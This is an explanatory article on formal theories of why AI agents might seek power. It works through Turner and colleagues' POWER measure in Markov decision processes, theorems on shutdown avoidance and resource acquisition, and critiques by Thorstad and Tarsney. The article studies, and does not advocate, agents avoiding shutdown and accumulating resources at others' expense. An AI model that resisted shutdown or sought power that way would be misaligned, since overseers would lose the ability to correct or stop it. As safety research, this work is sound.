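# How chance, competition for resources and long planning horizons change an AI agent's incentive to seek power

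## Power, incentives and discounting: the terms and the basic model

In AI research, an agent is a system that selects actions to reach a goal. Its power is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whatever its own goal is. Money, computing hardware, information and continued operation all add to its power. But gaining power takes time and can be risky. An agent that spends a week acquiring servers has a week less for the work it needed them for, and an agent that tries to take them from someone else may fail and end up worse off. What determines whether gaining power is worth the time and risk?

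The question matters for AI safety because of instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as survival or resources, serve a wide range of final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake). If the claim holds, agents built for quite different purposes could all have reason to acquire power, including power over people. Arguments of this kind often assume an unpredictable world, rivals for the same resources, or an agent that gives weight to the distant future. Each assumption may raise the gain from power, lower it or leave it unchanged, and working out which requires more precise terms than those in the original arguments.

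### From "drives" to a conjecture

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win any more games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Omohundro (2009) told a conference audience in *AGI-08 Talk* that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including winning at chess.

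*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later version of the argument, gives two reasons for acquiring resources early: the agent can use them for longer, and it can keep others from using them. The first reason applies only if the agent's goal extends into the future, and the second only if there are others who would take the resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to realise its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom hedged this more than later summaries tend to suggest. He wrote that investing in resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to acquire or convert them, or for agents that compete with others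 of similar power. An agent that starts late may find no resources left to take. He also allowed that an agent that steeply discounts the future might not bother to develop a useful technology.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves, from symmetries in the structure of an environment, that under stated conditions most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Near the end, the researchers extrapolate from their results and conjecture that optimal agents which weigh distant rewards almost as heavily as near ones would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Of the paper's claims, this one bears most directly on fears about AI. It remains a conjecture because the formal model has only one decision-maker and does not account for what others lose. The researchers state that they do not yet formally understand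 if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

### A small Markov decision process

These results use the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. In a five-state example, a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a state called "off", which it can never leave. If it goes right, it enters a hall, and from there it can step into room A or room B, where it then stays for good. "Off" is a terminal state, the usual way to model shutdown. The rooms are terminal states too, but a robot that goes right can still choose between them.

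So far, each action has had only one possible result. If the floor on the right is slippery, going right might lead to the hall nine times in ten and to "off" one time in ten. The transition probabilities of that action are then 0.9 and 0.1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

A reward function formally represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. The agent collects that number at every step it spends in the state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, for example "go right at the fork, then take room A".

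To compare policies, the model weighs later rewards against earlier ones using a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Economists more often speak of a discount rate, which is high when the discount factor is low. (Turner and colleagues use "discount rate" for γ itself, which can confuse readers from economics.) If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This number is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still matter.

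| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 |

The weight on future rewards shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero at a fixed horizon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, and all later steps carry the other 35. An agent is farsighted when γ is close to 1.

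Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step in "off", 0.9 in room A, 0.2 in room B, and nothing at the fork or in the hall, and that γ is 0.9. With the dry floor, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 5.4. Going right and taking room A is worth 0.9² × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29, because the rewards there are larger, though they start one step later. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats for the given reward function and discount factor. Here, it is to go right and take room A. With a short enough horizon, going left would be better, because the step through the hall gives no reward.

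### POWER, the formal measure

That calculation concerned one goal. Power was supposed to be the ability to achieve many, so Turner and colleagues take the best value an agent can obtain from a state and average it over a whole distribution of reward functions. They write the result in capitals, POWER, to keep it apart from the everyday word. In words, POWER is the average reward per step that an agent could secure from the next step onward if it played optimally for whichever goal it turned out to have. In symbols,

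POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V(s, γ) is the value of the optimal policy from state s, R(s) is the reward of state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The weights on the remaining steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the values would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

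Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the terminal state "off", the agent receives that state's reward, x, forever, so V − R is x × γ/(1 − γ). The fraction cancels in the formula for POWER, leaving the average of x, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2.

From the hall, the agent can choose the room with the higher reward, so it receives the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both are below x is x², so the larger one has probability density 2x. Its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Being able to choose between two lasting outcomes raises POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, and neither value depends on γ.

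For n rooms, the same argument gives n/(n + 1), so three rooms yield 3/4 and ten yield 10/11. Under these assumptions, each further option adds less than the one before. No position's power can exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment, which Turner and colleagues prove in general.

In some states, POWER depends on the discount factor γ. One state in the paper's example lets the agent either stay put or visit a neighbouring state from which it must come straight back. If the neighbouring state gives more reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. The POWER of the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 for an agent that looks one step ahead and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. A more farsighted agent has less POWER there because it gives more weight to the steps on which it has no choice.

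If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. For a farsighted agent, large differences in POWER therefore come from moves it cannot quickly undo.

One action is more power-seeking than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average. On the slippery floor, going right gives an average POWER of 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65, which is still higher than the 0.5 from going left.

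POWER is an average over possible goals, whereas an incentive belongs to one agent with one goal. The incentive is the gain in that agent's own expected value from acquiring power, minus any value lost in acquiring it. If "off" gives a reward of 0.95 per step and neither room gives more than 0.9, the robot gains nothing by going right, although the hall has more POWER. If the robot maximises long-run reward per step, and the rewards are again independent and uniform, it gains nothing by going right under one goal in three, because each of the three resting places is equally likely to give the highest reward.

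POWER also depends on the choice of distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal under consideration is to be in "off", then "off" has the highest POWER. To avoid relying on any single distribution, they prove theorems about what holds for most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

### Useful, worth the cost, pursued

Discussions of power-seeking often combine three claims that need different evidence: that power is useful, that the benefits of acquiring it outweigh the drawbacks, and that actual AI systems will pursue it.

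The claim that power is useful is nearly true by definition. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney quotes another philosopher, Gallow, who complains that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, its instrumental value is easy to establish and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney thinks the claim has more substance. He treats power as the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, practically every agent will choose it.

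Such clean comparisons are rare, as Tarsney concedes, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An example with three outcomes shows why we can't always say which of two positions is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is content with two of the outcomes but wants to avoid the third does better in the first position, where it can guarantee a good result, than in the second, where its chance of one is at most 4/5. An agent that values only one outcome does better in the second position, where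 it can get that outcome with probability 3/5 rather than 1/2.

Whether seeking power is worthwhile for an agent depends on how much better the more powerful position would be for it. Tarsney considers an agent that can keep its present position or gamble on a more powerful one, at the risk of a bad outcome. If the present position is worth 0.6 to the agent, the more powerful one 0.8, and failure 0, the gamble is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below one in four. If the present position is also worth 0.8, no risk of failure is acceptable.

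Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very serious downsides. In a world of many strong parties, where pursuing power is dangerous and rules out other pursuits, the usefulness of power is a relatively weak predictor of whether an agent will seek it.

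Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips also illustrates this point. After making them, the agent could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, but it would do so only as long as acquisition had no relevant downside and no better action was available. The benefit of rechecking is tiny, but it is enough to drive unlimited acquisition unless acquiring more has at least a small downside.

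Whether real AI systems will seek power is an empirical question about how developers train them and what they then do. The theorems of Turner and colleagues cover optimal policies in finite MDPs. They note that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect their key conclusions to generalise but have not proved it.

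Designers also choose the goals of real systems, with more or less success, rather than drawing them at random, and some goals discourage acquiring resources or power. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives*, from a discussion site on rationality and AI, gives the example of a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Tarsney leaves open the possibility that future agents will predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. In his chess robot example, Omohundro goes directly from the fact that money would help the robot win to the prediction that it will rob banks, without addressing these gaps.

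### Chance, rivalry and patience

An environment is random, in the sense used here, when the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. This differs from ignorance, whether the observer's or the agent's. An observer may not know what an agent's goal is, and the averaging in the definition of POWER can represent that doubt. The observer's doubt does not make the environment random, and Turner and colleagues stress that their results also apply when the reward function is known. The agent may also be ignorant of its environment. The robot in the hall may not know which door opens on which room, although each door always opens on the same one. It can find out by looking, and Tarsney shows that free information never shrinks the set of lotteries an agent can choose from. Looking cannot tell the robot how a coin that has not yet been tossed will land. If an agent that maximises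 expected value cannot look and has to choose once and for all, its own ignorance and randomness in the environment affect its choice in the same way. The difference matters when the agent can wait, investigate or keep a reserve.

Agents compete for resources when two or more of them can use a rival resource, one that becomes unavailable to the others when one agent uses it. They can compete without hostility. The chess robot has no preference for or against people; in Omohundro's account, it gives no weight to whoever is harmed when it takes what helps it win. Two programs that share a processor also compete without hostility. Agents can also have hostile goals without competing for resources, as when one agent wants another to fail.

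Power itself is not always a rival good either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that any one of them could have any topping by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the order. Once people want different toppings and will not give way, one person can have the power to get a result only if another lacks the power to block it.

A long planning horizon means a discount factor (γ) close to 1. The discount factor describes how much weight later rewards carry in the agent's choices, which is separate from how long a task the agent can complete. A chess program may search many moves ahead and finish a six-hour game, yet give no weight to anything after the game. An incompetent agent may weigh the next century as heavily as the next minute and be unable to plan an afternoon. The effective horizon is measured in steps, so its duration depends on how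 often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, which is under two minutes if the agent acts once a second and more than three months if it acts once a day.

Heavy discounting does not by itself rule out acquisition either, because it shrinks the present value of what an agent spends in the future along with what it gains. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts exponentially while its resources can grow only at a polynomial rate, limited by the speed of light. Such an agent need not ever stop expanding. If it launches one more probe a hundred million years from now, discounting shrinks the present value of the resources used for the launch and of those the probe would bring back by the same factor, apart from a constant. Discounting penalises the delay between spending resources to gain power and using that power.

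## What can be proved without chance, rivals or long horizons

The simplest theorems about power-seeking hold for a single agent, at any discount factor, in a world where every action has one certain result. They require a symmetry: under some relabeling of the states, everything the agent could do on one side of a choice must also be possible on the other. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for random environments too, but the argument is easiest to follow without randomness.

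### Swapping the rewards

In a variant of the fork example, turning left leads the robot into a corridor, from which it can only go on to "off". Turning right still leads to the hall, and from there to room A or room B. Both routes now take two steps to reach a place where the robot stays for good.

Suppose some reward function makes left the better choice, and we swap the reward of "off" with that of room A, and the reward of the corridor with that of the hall. The left route and the route to room A exchange values. The left route was worth more before the swap, so the route to room A is worth more now, and the robot should turn right. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function that makes left better is therefore paired with a different one that makes right better.

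The reverse is not true. If the robot preferred right because of room B, it may still prefer right after the swap, since room B keeps its reward. These are extra cases that favor right, with no matching cases that favor left.

Reward functions that give 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else illustrate the count. There are six of them, one for each state. Left is better when the 1 is in the corridor or in "off", and right is better when it is in the hall, room A or room B. The choice makes no difference when the 1 is at the fork. Right is therefore better for three of the functions and left for two, whether γ is 0.01 or 0.99.

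Turner and colleagues describe this count as a vote among all the permuted versions of a reward function, a set they call its orbit. In their theorems, "most" means only that, for any reward function, at least as many versions favour the side with more options as favour the other, so a tie qualifies. The definition also weights every version equally, though they acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

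### Results for any discount factor

To make the argument general, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by a list of the discounted time it spends in each state. For the route to room A, the entries are 1 for the fork, γ for the hall and γ²/(1−γ) for room A. The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. An agent's options at a given position are all the lists it can produce from there.

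One position contains a copy of another's options if swapping some pairs of states turns every list available at the second position into a list available at the first. The comparison can ignore lists that aren't uniquely best under any reward function. For example, a robot that can stay in either of two rooms never does better by walking back and forth between them than by staying in the better one.

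Proposition 6.6 applies this to POWER, the best value an agent can secure, averaged over goals. If one position contains a copy of another's options, it has at least as much POWER as the other under most permutations of any distribution over reward functions, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. If it also has a useful option with no counterpart in the other position, then for some distributions the permutations that give it more POWER than the other outnumber those that give it less.

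Proposition 6.9 extends the argument to actions. If the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, the action with more options tends to lead to more POWER and to be optimal, at every discount factor. The POWER claim also requires that the agent cannot get back to its starting point after taking the action with fewer options. The optimality claim requires that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions at the start. The fork with the corridor meets both conditions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. If the robot breaks the vase immediately, it loses options and gains none, so optimal policies tend to avoid doing so.

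The match must be exact, down to the length of each route, and exact matches are rare in real environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these symmetries are hard to satisfy.

### Results for average reward

A weaker symmetry is enough if the agent is average-optimal, meaning that it maximises its average reward per step in the long run. Passing through a corridor doesn't affect this average, because it depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. That share is 1 for a room where it stays and 1/2 for each of two rooms it alternates between.

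Theorem 6.13 compares sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the useful patterns outside the two sets, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. This holds even if the routes to the two sets differ in length and in what lies along them.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting place, a state where the agent can stay for ever. If the agent can also reach another resting place, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one. If it can reach a third, the tendency is strict for at least some reward functions. The corollary applies equally to shutdown and to room A. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot may still stop in the middle of a room and move on, since the corollary implies only that it is unlikely to stay on that spot for ever.

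Shutdown differs because the robot cannot leave "off" once it enters, so a tendency not to end up in "off" is a tendency to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost enters a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal to avoid the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's score.

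| Result | What it compares | Discount factor | Symmetry required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two positions | Any | Exact match of options |
| Proposition 6.9 | POWER and optimality of two actions | Any | Exact match of options, plus conditions on which states the agent can reach |
| Theorem 6.13 | Sets of long-run patterns | Average reward only | Match of long-run patterns |
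| Corollary 6.14 | One resting place against the rest | Average reward only | At least one other resting place |

### Does shutdown avoidance hold at every discount factor?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says that shutdown avoidance follows "for any discount rate". In his example, taken from Turner and colleagues' paper, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. He infers from a version of Proposition 6.9 that shutting down tends to be the worst of the three options at every discount rate γ. But Turner and colleagues derive shutdown avoidance only for average-optimal agents, using Corollary 6.14. Thorstad mentions this corollary only in a footnote, to spare readers the mathematics.

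The simplification changes the result. In that environment, the agent can shut down in one step, but it has to pass through the entrance to a room before reaching a place where it can stay. No relabelling removes the extra step, so Proposition 6.9 does not apply.

The original five-state fork, without the corridor, has the same feature, and there the claim is false. Suppose a reward function gives 0 in one state, 0.8 in another and 1 in the other three, and that γ is 0.5. There are 20 ways to assign those rewards to the five states. Going left to "off" is strictly better in nine of them, going right is strictly better in seven, and the other four are ties. Left is better more often because a robot that discounts heavily gives a lot of weight to its step in the hall, so a low reward there can outweigh a high reward in a room. If the robot maximises average reward instead, the reward in the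 hall has no effect, and going right is strictly better in eight assignments, going left in two, and the other ten are ties.

Making the robot more patient does not entirely remove the problem. For any discount factor γ below 1, replacing 0.8 with a number between γ and 1 gives the same nine-to-seven result, so avoiding shutdown no longer wins the vote for every reward function. Such reward functions are unusual, though. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, going right, and so avoiding shutdown, is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6. That is 58 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 65 per cent at γ = 0.9.

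Two weaker claims about shutdown hold at every discount factor. Turner and colleagues note that Proposition 6.6 implies a terminal state tends to have less POWER than a state in which the agent can either stay or move around. Proposition 6.9 also covers cases in which shutting down takes as long as the alternative, as with the corridor. For γ just below 1, Turner and colleagues show that differences in POWER carry over from the average-reward case, because POWER changes continuously with γ. They leave the matching claim about optimal actions to future work.

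### When the more powerful move is a detour

Optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition. Turner and colleagues show this with a counterexample, which Turner had earlier told as a story on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019) describes someone who can either go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. College is still open after trade school.

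We can treat the trade as a single state in which the student can stay for good, and the reward of each career as an independent random number between 0 and 1. A very farsighted student who starts in the trade can still end up in any of the three careers, so the POWER of that position is the average of the largest of three random numbers, which is 3/4. Starting at college leaves a choice between two careers, so its POWER is 2/3. Going to trade school is therefore the more power-seeking choice.

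Yet it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those where the trade is the best career. In the other two thirds, the student prefers one of the college careers, and a detour through the trade replaces a step in that career with a less rewarding one. The loss is small, but the student gets nothing in return because they will never use the extra option. POWER averages how well every possible student could do, whereas the optimal choice depends on what a particular student wants.

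According to TurnTrout, the example rules out any theorem that agents always head for the most powerful states they can reach. An agent's best course depends on where it starts, and some powerful states are too far out of the way. He wrote the post to correct his own reading of an early version of the theorems, after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake.

The detour is possible because someone who goes to trade school can still go to college. At a fork where each choice permanently rules out everything on the other side, and one side contains a copy of the other's long-run patterns, POWER and average-optimality rank the two choices the same way. Shutdown is an obvious example, and Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

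### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that the theorems depend on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent only does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the permutation argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

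He presents this as a dilemma. Anyone who accepts the result must also accept that giving AI systems a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same, but that means no longer counting states, and the argument that an agent would avoid shutdown depends on counting them.

The second reply seems right, and it weakens the argument somewhat, though less than Thorstad suggests. Many more goals distinguish between the things an agent could do in the world while it is running than between one sheep-counting state and another. The chess robot's goal depends on how many games it wins, for example, and every sheep-counting state is equally useless for that. But this reply relies on a judgement about which differences are likely to matter for an agent's goals, and the permutation argument was supposed to make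 such judgements unnecessary.

Tarsney avoids some of the difficulty by comparing lotteries. An agent that has been destroyed can bring about only one lottery, the one that follows from its doing nothing. An agent that survives can usually get roughly the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, and it can choose others as well. Its options then include the one it would have after shutdown, without any relabelling. The same reasoning applies to Dreamland, where the agent gains nothing by going in if it can count sheep outside. Tarsney admits that the argument involves some idealisation, and it fails if the agent's goal gives special value to being switched off.

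### Permuted goals and actual goals

Thorstad also questions whether the behavior favored by most permutations of an agent's goal is evidence of how the agent itself will act. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on its own values and shuts itself down. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

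He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he avoided being one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the number of permutations of the values in which he prefers a crime, but it hardly changes the chance that he would have turned out a criminal.

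This is a sound criticism of using the theorems to predict what a particular system will do, and Turner and colleagues concede much of it. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only when we have no other information, and designers do have some because they try to specify good rewards. But they reply that reward functions that avoid encouraging harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

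The disagreement is therefore about training. Thorstad expects capable systems trained on large amounts of human text to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst goals. As evidence, he asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies and rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model can recognise the moral objection to a plan when someone suggests it, but it is weak evidence about which goals would guide a system acting on its own over a long task.

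Thorstad also argues that resisting shutdown is different from setting out to disempower humanity. Resistance helps explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already seeking power over them, but not why it would seek that power. An agent could also want to stay switched on to save the whales. The theorems on shutdown do not show that an agent would seek power over people. The conjecture that farsighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is, he observes, an extrapolation without an extended argument.

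### Options that power cannot rank

Power does not always predict what an agent will choose, even when the agent's goals are unknown. In Tarsney's version of the permutation argument, the agent's utilities are random and no outcome is favoured in advance. If one position offers a relabelled copy of another's lotteries plus some extra ones, such an agent is at least as likely to choose the first position, but not necessarily more likely.

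His example has three outcomes. One action gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into the first of the pair, so the second action offers strictly more in this sense. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the single lottery, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the lottery with a 2/3 chance of the second outcome. Each preference is equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to choose the second action.

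The advantage becomes strict if the larger set contains the relabelled copy in its interior, meaning the agent can shift the probabilities a little in every direction from any lottery in the copy. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect by raising the agent's chance of success at whatever it attempts.

We cannot rank other pairs of positions without knowing something about the agent's goals. In the earlier choice, an easy-to-please agent prefers to rule out one outcome, while a hard-to-please agent prefers to make one more likely. Tarsney shows that the same conflict arises with any larger number of outcomes.

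An agent's choices are easier to predict when nearly absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so its set of lotteries includes every lottery available in any other position. Both easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents therefore consider this position at least as good as any other. Tarsney adds that expected utility changes continuously as the set of available lotteries changes, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But an agent that is already doing well still has little reason to gamble on it.

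### Agents that are not optimal

Trained systems rarely find the best policy, which affects both what counts as power and whether they seek it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with a huge number of actions in which an agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the others lead to a third.

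An optimal agent has more POWER on the right than on the left (3/4 against 2/3 if rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent is very farsighted). An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the right side offers it only one known result, with an average reward of 1/2, and it has more usable power on the left. In their analogy, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person playing the lottery has the power to win.

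In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) then showed that the permutation argument requires what they call retargetability, rather than optimality. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. More exactly, it is retargetable from set A to set B if there is a permutation of its settings that turns every setting under which it favours A into one under which it favours B.

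They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man game that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. A player that maximises utility survives in four of the six cases. So does a player that minimises utility, because the worst outcome is a fruit in four cases. A player that chooses at random but strongly favours high utility survives more than 99 per cent of the time in the same four cases as the maximiser. A player that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two cases and has an even chance in the other four. None of these rules favours death overall, since there are two ways to survive and one way to die. The argument does not apply to a player that heads for the ghost whatever its settings, because that player is not retargetable.

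Turner and Tadepalli also show that a larger set of options makes the tendency stronger, which the earlier paper had left open. Suppose n different permutations each redirect the decision-maker from A to B, and they never produce the same setting twice. Then at least n settings favour B for every one that favours A. If staying alive offers 500 copies of what dying offers, the ratio is at least 500 to 1.

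How far this applies to trained agents depends on what they can learn. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game with few rewards and many traps. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, never trains a policy that leaves the first room, so no choice of reward can redirect it to later rooms. An algorithm that explores further can learn to stay in the first room for a key when keys are worth more than swords, and to leave for a sword when someone swaps the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more prone to power-seeking.

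What the settings redirect also matters. Suppose four of the five available first actions kill the player. Most settings then lead to death if changing them redirects the player from one first action to another, but to survival if it redirects the player from one final outcome to another. The tendency towards power requires a decision-maker that responds to consequences, and Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are less worrying for one that can be redirected only between actions.

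Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár also address trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which Thorstad counts among the papers that build on the model of Turner and colleagues. Tarsney groups it with results that assume an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or has been trained to do so. If he is right, the paper relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal but still makes a substantial assumption about the kind of goal they have.

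Turner later expressed reservations about that assumption. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli say that they speak loosely when they treat a reward function as a trained agent's goal, and they cite Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reward changes the network that chooses the actions during training, but it does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those it was trained on. To connect their theorems with real systems, Turner and Tadepalli suppose that training with different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. They label this as speculation. If two quite different reward functions produced agents with the same goal, permuting the rewards would reveal little about what those agents would do.

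## How long planning horizons change the incentive

Gaining power usually means giving something up now for benefits later. The permutation argument shows which of two moves is better for most goals, but not how much an agent should give up for the better position. That depends on how the immediate loss compares with all the later benefits, whose weight depends on the discount factor γ.

### Power as an investment

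Suppose an agent receives a reward of x per step and can go on receiving it for ever. It can also give up 1/2 once, in the present step, and from the next step onward choose between x and a second outcome worth y per step. If y is lower than x, the agent has wasted its 1/2. If y is higher, it gains y − x on every later step. The weights of those steps add up to γ/(1−γ), so paying is worthwhile when

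(y − x) × γ/(1 − γ) > 1/2

This works much like a payback rule in business. If y exceeds x by 0.1, the undiscounted benefits take five steps to make up for the initial loss of 1/2. The inequality holds when the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is longer than this recovery time plus one step, since the benefits start one step after the loss. Here the horizon must exceed six steps, so γ must be above 0.83. If y exceeds x by only 0.01, the horizon must exceed 51 steps.

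To find the share of goals that make the payment worthwhile, let x and y be independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent should pay if y exceeds x by more than t = (1−γ)/(2γ), which happens with probability (1−t)²/2. At γ = 1/3, t is 1, and y cannot exceed x by more than 1, so the agent should never pay at this discount factor or any lower one. The table also gives the shares for agents whose payment buys three or ten extra outcomes instead of one.

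| Discount factor γ | Required lead | One extra outcome | Three extra outcomes | Ten extra outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 27% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 35% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 45% | 69% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 49.5% | 74% | 90% |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 91% |

With one extra outcome, the share never passes half, however patient the agent is, because the extra outcome is worse than x for half of all goals. With n extra outcomes, the limit is n/(n+1), the chance that x is not the best of the n + 1 outcomes.

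Extra options cannot make up for a lack of patience either. At γ = 0.5 the required lead is 0.5, so an agent that already receives more than 0.5 per step can't gain enough from new outcomes, however many there are, and the share stays below half.

The size of the gain matters too. An agent whose reward would rise from 0.1 to 1 per step should make the sacrifice at any discount factor above 0.36. An agent that is badly off now would therefore not need much patience to want the near-absolute power that Tarsney discusses.

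Paying raises the agent's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3 whatever the discount factor. But POWER is an average per step, so it doesn't reflect how many steps the agent cares about. An increase of 1/6 per step is worth 1/6 in total at γ = 0.5 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. So two agents can face the same price for the same gain in POWER, and only the more patient one has an incentive to pay.

### Paying before the goal is known

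An agent that must decide before it learns its goal expects a reward of 1/2 per step if it settles and 2/3 if it can choose later. It should therefore accept a loss of 1/2 to keep its choice open when γ/(1−γ) × 1/6 exceeds 1/2, which means when γ exceeds 0.75. At γ = 0.8 it accepts the loss, even though it won't fully recover it under about 62 per cent of the goals it might turn out to have, because the gains under the other 38 per cent are large enough to compensate.

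*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of their paper on optimal policies, describes an agent that receives a new task from time to time, drawn from a known distribution, and has as much idle time as it needs between tasks. To do well over many tasks, the agent should use its idle time to move to the position with the highest average optimal value, which is also the position with the most POWER. A general-purpose assistant waiting for its next request would be in a similar situation if it cared about its success across requests, but it would have no reason to prepare for the next request if it cared only about the present one.

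### The two limits

At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. No goal then justifies the payment in the investment example, because all the benefits come later. POWER at this limit is the average best reward one step away, so a position next to three dead ends and a position next to three rooms with many exits both have a POWER of 3/4. Turner and colleagues show that no next step is more likely than another to be optimal if the environment has no randomness and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

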